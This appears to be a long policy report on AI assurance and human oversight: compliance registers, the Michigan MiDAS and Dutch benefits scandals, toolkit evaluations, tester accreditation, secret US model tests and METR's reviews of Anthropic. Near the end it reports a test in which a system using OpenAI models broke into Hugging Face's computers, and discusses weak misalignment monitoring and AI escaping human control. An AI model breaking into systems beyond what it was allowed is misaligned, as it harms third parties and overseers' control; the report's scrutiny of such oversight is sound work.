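Public records seldom show whether agencies complete the assessments they are supposed to, because a count of finished assessments means little without the number of systems that needed one. There is even less evidence on whether oversight works once a system is in use, and much of it comes from inquiries and lawsuits after something has gone wrong. In both Michigan and the Netherlands, involving officials in the process did not prevent thousands of wrongful fraud accusations.

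### Canada's assessments and its register

Canada's scored questionnaire has one of the longest records. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early newspaper report that only one assessment had been submitted, by the Treasury Board itself, and that the defence department had failed to carry one out. Departments had published 18 assessments by April 2024, according to Western News' *Proposed AI legislation* (2024), and 22 by that August, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024).

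In November 2025, the Canadian government released its first register of federal AI, which lists 409 systems in 42 departments and agencies. Dividing 22 by 409 gives about 5%, but this isn't a compliance rate, because the two counts are 15 months apart and the register includes projects at an early stage. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) also found that departments use 86% of the listed systems internally, for efficiency. A tool that translates staff emails, for example, can be on the register without needing an assessment, because it plays no part in decisions about people.

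Counting only the other 14%, or about 57 systems, wouldn't solve the problem. Some of those may make no decisions, such as a chatbot that gives opening hours, while some internal systems greatly affect people. Blycha and colleagues note that the 2023 amendments extended the directive to internal services, so a tool that ranks staff for promotion could need an assessment. The register also omits AI inside low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025).

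A government body can comply with the rules without having done any assessments. *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question by the immigration department (IRCC), lists the Immigration and Refugee Board as having done no assessments and bought no AI services. Unless the Board had built a system of its own, it had nothing to assess. IRCC reported that it had published more assessments than any other department and had received a perfect score for compliance in a government management review. An outsider would also need to know how many of IRCC's systems required an assessment, because a department that had published ten would be fully compliant if it had ten such systems but not if it had 30.

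In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the law professor Teresa Scassa suggests linking the register's entries to the available assessments. She notes that departments are meant to publish these assessments on the government's open data portal, and "some are". If each entry also stated whether the system needed an assessment and, if not, why, anyone could calculate the compliance rate.

This would still reveal little about oversight. Das and colleagues found that the register covers AI systems' suppliers, data sources and technical capabilities, but systematically obscures the discretion and training of the people who operate them. They conclude that it presents AI as reliable equipment, when it should also help people contest decisions. They studied the register, not the systems, so a department may train its reviewers thoroughly without saying so in its entry. But someone refused a benefit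 can't use the entry to find out whether an officer checks refusals.

### Counts from Britain and the United States

British central government departments must publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions or deals directly with the public. In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records in January 2025 and criticised the slow progress. That seems low for the whole of central government, but working out how low would require a list of the tools that qualify.

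New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to job applicants.

The 18 reports came from fewer than 5% of the employers, but the other 373 weren't necessarily breaking the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. A company whose recruiters can overrule the software may decide that it doesn't need an audit, even if they never overrule it. Canada's directive avoids this because it also covers systems that only assist an officer.

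The number of cases found also depends on how closely inspectors look. The city's enforcement agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

In April 2025, the White House budget office gave US federal agencies a year to apply minimum practices, including human oversight, to "high-impact" AI or stop using it. Agencies can obtain waivers from their chief AI officers, who can also decide that a particular use isn't high-impact. An agency could therefore raise its compliance rate either by fixing its systems or by reclassifying them. For example, if 60 of an agency's 100 high-impact systems comply and it reclassifies 25 of the other 40, its rate rises from 60% to 80% without any change to the systems.

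### Ontario's auditors check the files

The share of suppliers with the relevant documents is clearer when an auditor requests them from every supplier in a fixed group. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province chose suppliers of AI scribes, which turn conversations between doctors and patients into medical notes. Of the 20 approved suppliers, five had not submitted the security and privacy assessments that the bidding rules required. Eleven had submitted no third-party audit report or security certification.

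The evaluators had also noticed wrong, invented or missing information in the notes produced by most of the approved suppliers' systems, but the province approved those suppliers anyway. Even a supplier with complete documents could have a system that records the wrong drug.

The auditors also found that only 1,800 of the province's 55,000 public servants, or 3%, had completed its course on responsible AI by August 2025. The course is voluntary, so this isn't a breach, and many of those staff may rarely use AI. But Ontario would get a Yes on a checklist that accepted the course materials as evidence of training, and the completion figure is much more informative than that.

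The province had a process for approving AI projects, but its ministry had not set roles, guidelines or timelines for tracking them after approval. If no one is responsible for follow-up, an agency can comply with its approval process and never find out whether the safeguards worked.

### Michigan: fraud findings with and without staff

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. It compared information from claimants and employers, and sent a questionnaire to people whose records didn't match. The claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a US federal appeals court case, alleged that many questionnaires went to online accounts people no longer checked, and that failing to answer within ten days led to an automatic finding of fraud. They said the penalty could be four times the benefit, and the agency could seize wages and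 tax refunds to collect it.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from the system's first two years. Charette (2018), in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, reports the results, from which the approximate totals in the last row follow:

| | Software alone | Some human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share that were wrong | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number wrong | 34,200 | 9,900 |

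The agency's process did not require anyone to review cases in the first group before it accused people. The error rate was about half as high where staff took part, but their involvement may not explain the difference, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of case. Even with staff involved, the agency wrongly accused about 9,900 people.

A mismatch between two records can have an innocent cause. Suppose a claimant earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven. If the software spreads her earnings evenly over the quarter, she appears to have earned about $460 in each week she claimed benefits. An official who sees only this weekly figure may well confirm the accusation. The official would need her actual dates of employment to catch the mistake.

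Many framework checks would have missed these errors. Under AI Verify, the agency could have answered Yes to the check on the human role by documenting that no person reviewed the automatic findings. A rule like Canada's, which requires a person to make the final decision in higher-risk cases, could have prevented the first group of findings from being made automatically. It might not have helped with the second group, in which people were already involved. An override log alone wouldn't have revealed the false accusations that staff accepted.

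The fault would have been easy to find by rechecking a small random sample of the automatic findings. In a sample of 20, about 17 would likely have been wrong. The agency could also have tracked how often people won their appeals, although that would have missed anyone who never saw the accusation.

The agency stopped making automatic findings in 2015. The Michigan Supreme Court did not rule until 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the agency for violating their constitutional rights.

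### The Netherlands: reviewers without reasons

The Dutch tax authority had officials review applications for childcare benefits that its risk model selected. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials received no information about why an application had a high score. They could investigate the family but couldn't check the basis for the score.

One factor in the score was whether the applicant was Dutch. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory. An official who saw only a high score could not tell that nationality had contributed to it, and might reasonably have taken the score as a sign that something was wrong.

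The model was only one part of the affair. *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary inquiry's report, criticised fraud investigations that treated parents as a group and an "all-or-nothing" approach to repayment. Parents who couldn't prove they had paid a small part of their own childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit. Thousands of families got into serious financial trouble, and the government resigned in January 2021.

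An assessor using a framework that only required checking whether a person was in the loop would have found nothing wrong. AI Verify's check on organising information for different users might have revealed the missing reasons if an assessor had asked what the reviewers could see. A software test comparing risk scores by nationality could have revealed the discrimination.

A test with planted errors would have been less useful against the repayment policy, because such tests measure overseers against a standard, and here the standard itself was causing harm. Suppose a parent received €10,000 and couldn't prove €200 of her own payments. An official who demanded the full €10,000 back would have been following the agency's practice, so the test would have marked that decision correct.

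### Ben Green's case against relying on overseers

Ben Green's article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches depend on people overseeing algorithms effectively, and that the evidence suggests they can't.

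Green's second objection is that these policies can do harm even when everyone follows them. An agency may adopt a faulty or controversial system because human review makes it look safe. If the system then hurts people, the agency and its supplier can blame the official who approved the output. A caseworker who gets 20 seconds per file is easy to blame, although the managers who chose the software and set the workload had far more control over the result.

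Green proposes that agencies justify a system before using it, in two stages:

1. The agency shows that it is appropriate to use an algorithm for the decision at all, and that empirical evidence supports any human oversight it plans to rely on.
2. The public gets to review this justification through a democratic process, which must approve it before the agency can adopt the system.

For example, a housing agency that wanted officials to check an algorithm's recommendations would first have to test whether they could spot its errors. If the officials caught only 5 of 50 planted errors, the agency couldn't cite their review as a safeguard. It would have to redesign the process and test it again, find another safeguard, or give up the algorithm.

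The proposal rightly places the burden of proof on the agency, which controls the software, staff and data needed for a test. It would also have forced Michigan's agency to defend the use of automatic findings before making any. In the Netherlands, public review might have exposed the use of nationality, but the repayment policy could easily have survived if most voters at the time favoured strict treatment of suspected fraud.

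Green's reading of the evidence on overseers is somewhat too pessimistic as a general rule. In several experiments published since 2022, warnings, feedback or time to check improved people's performance. Some oversight arrangements work much better than others, which strengthens the case for testing each one before relying on it.

### Someone to appeal to

The best reply to Green is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Someone accused of fraud may need to explain that she was in hospital when the questionnaire arrived. An official can listen, ask for a hospital letter and withdraw the accusation, but software that only checks whether ten days have passed can't. If agencies drop human review because reviewers do badly in tests, people in her position may have no one to explain their circumstances to.

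This is a strong objection to full automation, but Green doesn't argue for that. Under his proposal, an agency that can't show that its oversight works may have to give up the algorithm and keep the official. A weaker version of the rule that tests only the overseers would be dangerous, because an agency could satisfy it by removing them.

Checking every output and hearing appeals are also different jobs. Suppose an agency makes 12,000 decisions a month and has 600 staff hours for review. If it checks every decision, it has three minutes for each. If it reviews only appeals and receives 400, it can give each one an hour and a half. The appeals will be much more thorough, but they won't help people who don't know that the decision was wrong or who can't face challenging it. A sensible agency would keep some hours for rechecking a random sample of unappealed decisions.

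A right of appeal isn't enough if the person hearing the appeal won't depart from a bad rule. Dutch parents could go to court, but they lost for years because the country's highest administrative court upheld the strict approach to repayment until October 2019.

### What users say about the toolkits

Users' accounts help explain why organisations often leave assessments unfinished or treat them as a formality. The fullest official figures come from Australia's pilot of a draft impact assessment in late 2024. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale*, staff from the 21 agencies reported 43 assessments. Of these, 22 ended after a short first stage because the risks seemed low, and 14 went on to the longer assessment. The agencies didn't say which type the other seven were.

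None of the 14 longer assessments was finished, and none got through its legal review. The pilot lasted only three months, and the agencies' lawyers usually needed at least several weeks to give advice. This may be partly because the deadline was short and the work was voluntary.

Participants' opinions were fairly positive. In 23 survey responses, 57% rated the process four out of five for usefulness, although none gave it a five. About two-thirds said it had helped them find risks that their existing processes would have missed, and 41% said it had led to changes in the project. The last figure is the most encouraging, because someone could check whether a project changed. The survey doesn't show whether the changes made the systems safer.

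Rating the risks was the hardest part, and 43% of responses reported in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations* mentioned it as a challenge. Participants also said officials "don't know what they don't know". Officials had to rate each risk after allowing for their planned safeguards, so an official who assumed human review would catch most errors could rate a dangerous system as low-risk.

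Underrating risks at the first stage could undermine the whole process, because a low rating lets a project skip the remaining questions. The agency acknowledges that some projects may have stopped there because staff didn't recognise the risks. For example, an official who has never heard of automation bias is unlikely to mark it as a risk, and so may never reach the questions about it.

In Britain, the research programme Responsible AI UK held an online workshop in April 2025 for people from government, industry and universities. The programme's *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025) reports that small firms struggle to justify the cost of a toolkit when they can't estimate its value. Companies also hesitate to invest in one that new rules may soon make obsolete. The makers of one transparency toolkit admitted they lacked the capacity to keep it up to date.

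Participants thought that most toolkits are developed without much input from their intended users. They warned that a toolkit can become a box-ticking exercise if it isn't part of everyday work. An assessment may also come so late in a project that fixing the problems is expensive. If a team discovers a week before launch that reviewers can't see the reasons for a recommendation, it has a strong incentive to launch anyway.

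One of the more favourable accounts concerns a set of cards with questions about responsible innovation. Managers at Kainos, a software company, used the cards in their projects and answered a weekly survey for eight weeks. They said the cards helped their teams ask whether AI was the right tool, a question that toolkits rarely include. They also worried about the extra time and how clients would react. Many workshop participants were researchers or people who develop such tools, so their criticisms are more persuasive than their praise.

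Dutch public bodies piloted an assessment of algorithms' effects on fundamental rights. The Government of the Netherlands' *FRAIA pilot report* (2024) recommends clarifying how this assessment relates to the others that organisations complete. It also suggests coordinating the work when several municipalities use the same algorithm. Towns that buy the same system could share one analysis of the software, but each would still have to examine its own human reviewers.

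BCG's *Trust Imperative 5.0*, written with the software company Salesforce, found that governments in ten countries were commonly unsure what evidence was sufficient and who had the authority to decide, which led to delays and duplicated work. Both companies benefit when governments adopt more AI, so they have a reason to emphasise delay over harm. However, the finding fits what Australian officials said about legal review.

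### How many tools anyone has tested

Even a toolkit that people like and complete may not make AI systems safer. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 226 tools and found signs that the makers of 82 of them (36.3%) had tested them for usability or effectiveness.

Probably far fewer than 82 tools have been shown to be effective, because the reviewers accepted hypothetical case studies and tests of a tool's code as validation. They also counted usability tests, which show only that people can use a tool. Europe's ALTAI checklist is among their examples of validated tools, but a hospital can't learn from its trial with volunteers whether completing the checklist reduces mistakes.

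The other 144 tools may be useful even without published trials, and experts built some of them in consultation with the people concerned. But an agency choosing between two of these tools has little to go on besides their makers' reputations.

Tools for overseers are especially rare. Of the 82 validated tools, 78% were at least partly for developers and only 11% were for end users, who include people who act on an AI system's output. That means about nine of the original 226 tools were both validated and for end users. About a quarter of the validated tools covered monitoring after launch, when an agency could find out whether its reviewers were catching errors.

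The Ada Lovelace Institute's report, which Think Digital Partners covered, also warned that the UK government lacked ways to measure whether its AI oversight was working. Departments could start by rechecking a random sample of past decisions each year and publishing how many were wrong and how many of those a reviewer had approved.

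## Who checks the answers and what a result is worth

The company that built an AI system, a tester it hired and a public auditor can all report on the same system, but their reports don't deserve equal trust. In 2026, outside reviewers of the AI company Anthropic concluded that its monitoring was weaker than its public evidence suggested. But such reviewers depend on the company for access. The new schemes for approving testers also barely cover whether a tester can measure human oversight.

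### Five kinds of checker

The table gives the usual position, although contracts and national laws vary.

| Checker | Access | Independence | Liability | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | Complete | None | Answers for false claims and often for harm | The organisation |
| Hired tester | Whatever the client shares | Limited, because the client can hire someone else next time | Mostly to the client, under the contract | The client |
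| Accredited tester | Whatever the client shares | Limited for the same reason, but another body has checked the firm | As for a hired tester, and it can lose its accreditation | The client |
| Public auditor | Often a legal right to see public bodies' records | High | Answers to a legislature and rarely compensates anyone | Taxpayers |
| Regulator | Can often demand documents | High, though governments and industry may press it | Courts can overturn its decisions | Taxpayers or industry fees |

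A client who pays for tests can distort the results even if every tester is honest. Suppose a supplier's chatbot gives safe answers 94% of the time and customers want 95%. In a test with 100 prompts, the chatbot has about a 44% chance of scoring 95 or more by luck. If the supplier commissions three separate tests and publishes only the best, the chance rises to about 83%. Making the supplier disclose every test would prevent this, but accrediting the testers wouldn't.

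Governments usually call a hired outside firm a third party. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) use a stricter definition in *Going pro?*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They call a firm under contract to its client a second party and reserve "third party" for reviewers with no such contract. They acknowledge that the line is often blurred. Still, a customer who reads "independently tested" should ask who chose the tester.

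Testers' access to information can matter as much as their independence. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that testers often struggle to get the information they need, partly because clients worry about commercial secrets. Its list of what testers may need includes training data, the model and records of how the client monitors the system. The list doesn't include time with the people who review the system's outputs, and without that, testers can't measure how many errors those reviewers catch.

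### Singapore accredits firms

Singapore plans to help customers choose a tester through the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* (AI TAP). A minister announced the programme on 18 May 2026, and it is due to launch by the third quarter of the year. According to the Singapore Economic Development Board (2026), businesses struggle to identify capable testing firms because there is no clear definition of a qualified one.

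The programme is for firms that test generative AI applications as a service. Assessors check the testing a firm says it can do against guidelines such as the IMDA's starter kit. They also look at the firm's track record, finances and capacity, and whether it can do everything it advertises. The firm must commit to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, so a firm whose methods have fallen behind shouldn't keep it for long.

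Singapore's published criteria don't mention independence from clients, so a firm that earned 80% of its income from one chatbot supplier could apparently meet all of them and then test that supplier's products. In Britain, by contrast, accreditors confirm that an organisation can work impartially as well as competently.

Accreditation also doesn't require experience in testing human overseers. The starter kit covers software, so a firm could be excellent at finding a medical chatbot's errors but not know how to test whether nurses notice them. A hospital that wants both would have to ask separately about the firm's experience with testing overseers.

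The AI Verify Foundation says that accreditation is "not a guarantee or certification that AI systems are completely safe" and that the testing doesn't cover changes made afterwards. If a supplier updates its chatbot the day after testing, the customer has a report on the old version. The customer also remains responsible for deciding which risks to accept.

AI Verify has "no pass or fail" and launched with a similar disclaimer about safety and bias. A supplier that advertises its system as "AI Verify approved" is therefore claiming an approval that AI Verify doesn't offer.

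### Britain starts with people

The UK government considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: certifying individual professionals, certifying procedures such as bias audits, and accrediting firms. It chose to start with professionals because it thought the market wasn't mature enough for the other two. It estimates that 524 companies offer AI assurance in the UK and admits that the quality of their work is unclear.

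The UK government's first step is to form a consortium that will write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills AI assurance requires. A certification or registration scheme could follow, perhaps beginning with auditors. The government also promised £11 million for new assurance methods.

Britain's caution and Singapore's speed are both reasonable, because Singapore is accrediting firms for a narrow job with a written guide, whereas British firms do everything from testing models to reviewing company policies. Certifying a procedure too early could also suggest that experts agree on it when they don't. Cost is another concern. Many firms opted out of an older international scheme for certifying cybersecurity products because of the expense, and approval took six months to a year on average.

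Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work in or know about assurance. The interviewees broadly agreed that an assurance professional needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each and about who should award certificates. Some warned that certification might not make the work more effective.

Langer and colleagues consider psychology necessary for designing experiments on overseers, but it is not one of those three areas. A certified assessor could therefore give an expert opinion on a bank's oversight policy and still not know how to plant errors or count false alarms. Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification "tracks" for different specialisms, and a track in testing human oversight would fill this gap.

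### Public auditors write down what they will ask

Britain's National Audit Office has produced an AI auditing catalogue with the audit offices of Brazil, Finland, Germany, Norway and the Netherlands. The catalogue lists AI-specific risks and what auditors expect public bodies to do about them at each stage of a system's life, from governance and data to live operation. An accompanying tool sets out the controls auditors should look for and helps teams collect evidence.

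One stated aim is to help public bodies "avoid surprises at audit". Agencies that know the audit questions in advance can keep the right records from the start. This is especially useful for logs, such as override logs, because nobody can recreate them later. Agencies may, however, prepare documents for the auditor without changing the reviewers' workload.

An auditor can reduce this risk by looking beyond the documents. The audits in Ontario and New York are good evidence that a second public body can catch what the first one missed. But public auditors mainly examine government, so they are unlikely to audit a private lender.

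### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. To meet it, an organisation has to assess risks, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct any problems. A certificate means that an outside body has examined this management system and found that it meets the standard, not that anyone has tested a particular AI product.

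A certified bank could have a written procedure for reviewing loan recommendations, and its credit officers could still approve every recommendation within seconds. A good auditor might discover this if the bank's own rules require it to monitor overrides. But the auditor would be checking whether the bank follows and improves its procedures, and wouldn't normally test how many errors the officers catch.

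The certificate also applies only within its scope, so if it covers only the bank's fraud department, it provides no evidence about loans. The body that issued it needs checking too. In September 2025, according to the UK government, Britain's accreditation service was still piloting accreditation for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001.

### What a result does in law and in the market

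A published voluntary test result gives customers something to compare, but it has no special legal status. If the result is false, the company may face a claim for misleading customers. If it is true but irrelevant, such as a robustness score offered as proof of human oversight, customers have to notice the mismatch themselves.

A buyer can give a test result more force by making it a condition of a contract. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, proposes this for US federal purchasing. Suppliers would have to provide evidence of what they checked, how they checked it and how much uncertainty remained. Taylor, who helped set up the federal AI safety effort and now runs an AI company, points to cryptography, where a similar scheme for validating products has run since 1995 and helped create a market for trustworthy ones. But a condition works only if the buyer enforces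 it. Ontario, for example, approved suppliers with missing documents.

In the EU, a high-risk AI system has to pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market. Under Article 43 of the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the provider of a credit-scoring system carries out this assessment itself. Outside bodies are involved mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside checks, such as many medical devices. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't replace the assessment, because it covers the organisation and not the system.

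Results can also matter after harm occurs. A Texas law passed in 2025 protects a company from liability if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI guidance or another recognised framework. This gives companies a legal reason to follow an otherwise voluntary framework. Elsewhere, a court may treat a completed framework as some evidence of reasonable care, but a claimant can counter this with a log showing that reviewers spent five seconds on each file.

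The risk of lawsuits can discourage companies from testing their overseers. If a bank learns that its officers catch only 5 of 50 planted errors and changes nothing, that result would help anyone who sues it, while a bank that never ran the test has no such record. A law could reduce the problem by protecting companies that test, publish and correct what they find, and penalising those that don't test.

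Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, and developers will not be able to skip one in a bad year. The value of the audits will still depend on who picks the auditors and what the auditors can see.

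### The American tests that outsiders can't read

An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models, and the White House finalised it by the August 2026 deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests assess, before companies release a model, whether it can carry out cyberattacks. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House didn't publish the document, the measurements or a start date.

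The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four government bodies on 1 September. It alleged a "secret de facto regulatory regime" in its complaint, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. The government soon released 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly everything of substance was blacked out.

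The two sides then agreed to narrow the request. On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that it did so despite the September agreement. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes what the government's index lists:

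| Record | Pages | Main reasons for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law and confidential government deliberation |
| A draft executive order, cited as covering the legal authority | 7 | Confidential deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages about "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before release | 46 | National security, the cybersecurity law and commercial secrets |

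The government said that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these reasons by 6 November.

The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. If it published its hacking tasks, developers could train models on them, and the scores would stop measuring general ability. Criminals could also use detailed results to find the model that is best at hacking a hospital. Companies might not volunteer if their customer lists became public.

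These arguments are weaker for the framework's general rules. Taylor argues that secrecy isn't necessary for security, since the encryption algorithms protecting federal systems are public. The comparison is imperfect because an exam question loses its value once everyone knows it, while a good encryption algorithm stays secure. But the government could still publish which abilities it tests, who makes the decisions and how a company can challenge them, just as a driving test has public rules and an unannounced route. Taylor proposes a public set of tests alongside the classified ones.

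*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026, for Protect Democracy) claims that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products and which customers get access. The index partly supports the claim about customers, since officials wrote to AI companies about which partners they had cleared. It doesn't show that the government can block a release, and officials describe the process as voluntary. Protect Democracy's strongest point is about legal authority, because explaining the legal basis for a test would probably not help a hacker.

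The tests may well be useful to the officials who see the results. For anyone else, a company's statement that its model had passed would be almost worthless, because they wouldn't know what the model had to do or how badly it could have done and still passed.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has allowed more outside scrutiny. One part of its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intend). METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed that part in October.

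Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

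The most important finding is that METR's agreement depends on the model's limited capabilities. Its conclusion may therefore not hold for more capable models, even if Anthropic keeps the same safeguards.

METR's review took place under conditions that were far from ideal. METR relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review. Anthropic did neither, and METR didn't change its conclusions. That counts in Anthropic's favour, but readers learn that a company had a veto only if the company doesn't use it or lets the reviewer disclose it.

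Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". A Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), reports that six METR staff received this access and that Anthropic gave up its veto over publication.

METR's next reviews had better evidence but gave readers less of it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing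 information that could help other AI developers.

That is a plausible reason, since details of how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to competitors. METR was also free to publish its overall conclusions and to say where redactions mattered. But because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, other experts can't check whether METR chose the right one. It would help to let a second evaluator see the same evidence privately and reach its own conclusion.

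#### Can METR be independent?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close ties to Anthropic and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that such ties would probably disqualify METR under the rules for financial auditors.

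METR, however, runs on donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Its reviews include criticisms that Anthropic can't have welcomed, which suggests that these ties haven't silenced it. Those criticisms don't show that METR would be as harsh if a finding threatened a major product launch. Gyges is clearly right that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, which can stay when the bank wants it to leave.

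The other leading companies may offer less. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that these fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. Apollo benefits from demand for such evaluations because it conducts them, but its conditions are sensible.

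Cotra (2026) raises a more basic problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*: there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. An accountant can check a company's cash against its bank statements, but METR has no equivalent check. Reviewers therefore have to rely more on judgement, which makes it more important for others to see their evidence. Human oversight of loans or medical advice is easier to measure, because an assessor can often establish the right answer and count the errors a reviewer caught.

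### The case for voluntary frameworks, and the case against

Governments argue that voluntary frameworks give companies and customers a common vocabulary. This vocabulary is useful when both sides work from the same framework. For example, a hospital that asks a supplier for an "override log" is more likely to get one if both have read the same guide. The vocabulary is much less reliable across frameworks. Official documents still define terms as basic as "evaluation" and "third party" differently, and one published crosswalk matches an outlier detector to a category on workforce diversity.

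The argument that entry costs are low has better support. AI Verify's software is free, Singapore doesn't charge testers for accreditation, and a pilot test of a hospital's report-summarising application took the two teams about 30 hours. Staff time is still an expense, and small British firms struggled to justify it. Low costs also achieve little if they cover only the paperwork and nobody does the more expensive test of the people.

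Voluntary practice can also develop before the law does. METR's team had employee-like access to Anthropic more than a year before Illinois's first compulsory audits, so legislators can learn from what went wrong, including the redactions. Singapore has proposed an international standard for testing generative AI after trying its own methods. But companies can scale back what they volunteered, as Mowshowitz says OpenAI has done.

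Critics worry most about false confidence. METR's October review is direct evidence for this, because the public material made Anthropic's monitoring look stronger than the withheld examples did. The World Privacy Forum's 38% figure, which the UK government cites, is weaker evidence because it includes tools that only mentioned a disputed measure. A good test would be to show buyers a completed checklist, ask how many errors they expect the supplier's reviewers to catch, and compare their answers with the number the reviewers actually catch.

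Companies can also miss harm when they check themselves. During a test in the summer of 2026, a system using OpenAI's models broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Taylor, Hugging Face spotted and stopped the break-in itself, five days before OpenAI realised that its own test was responsible. Taylor therefore objects to a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body funded by the leading AI companies, because it would put the measuring inside the institutions being measured.

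There is little evidence that voluntary frameworks delay binding rules. AI Verify was still voluntary in 2026, four years after its launch, but Singapore may prefer it that way. The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because technical standards were late, and Illinois passed its audit law even though many voluntary frameworks were already available. To show that a framework caused a delay, critics would need evidence that, for example, legislators dropped a bill because companies had promised to follow the framework instead.
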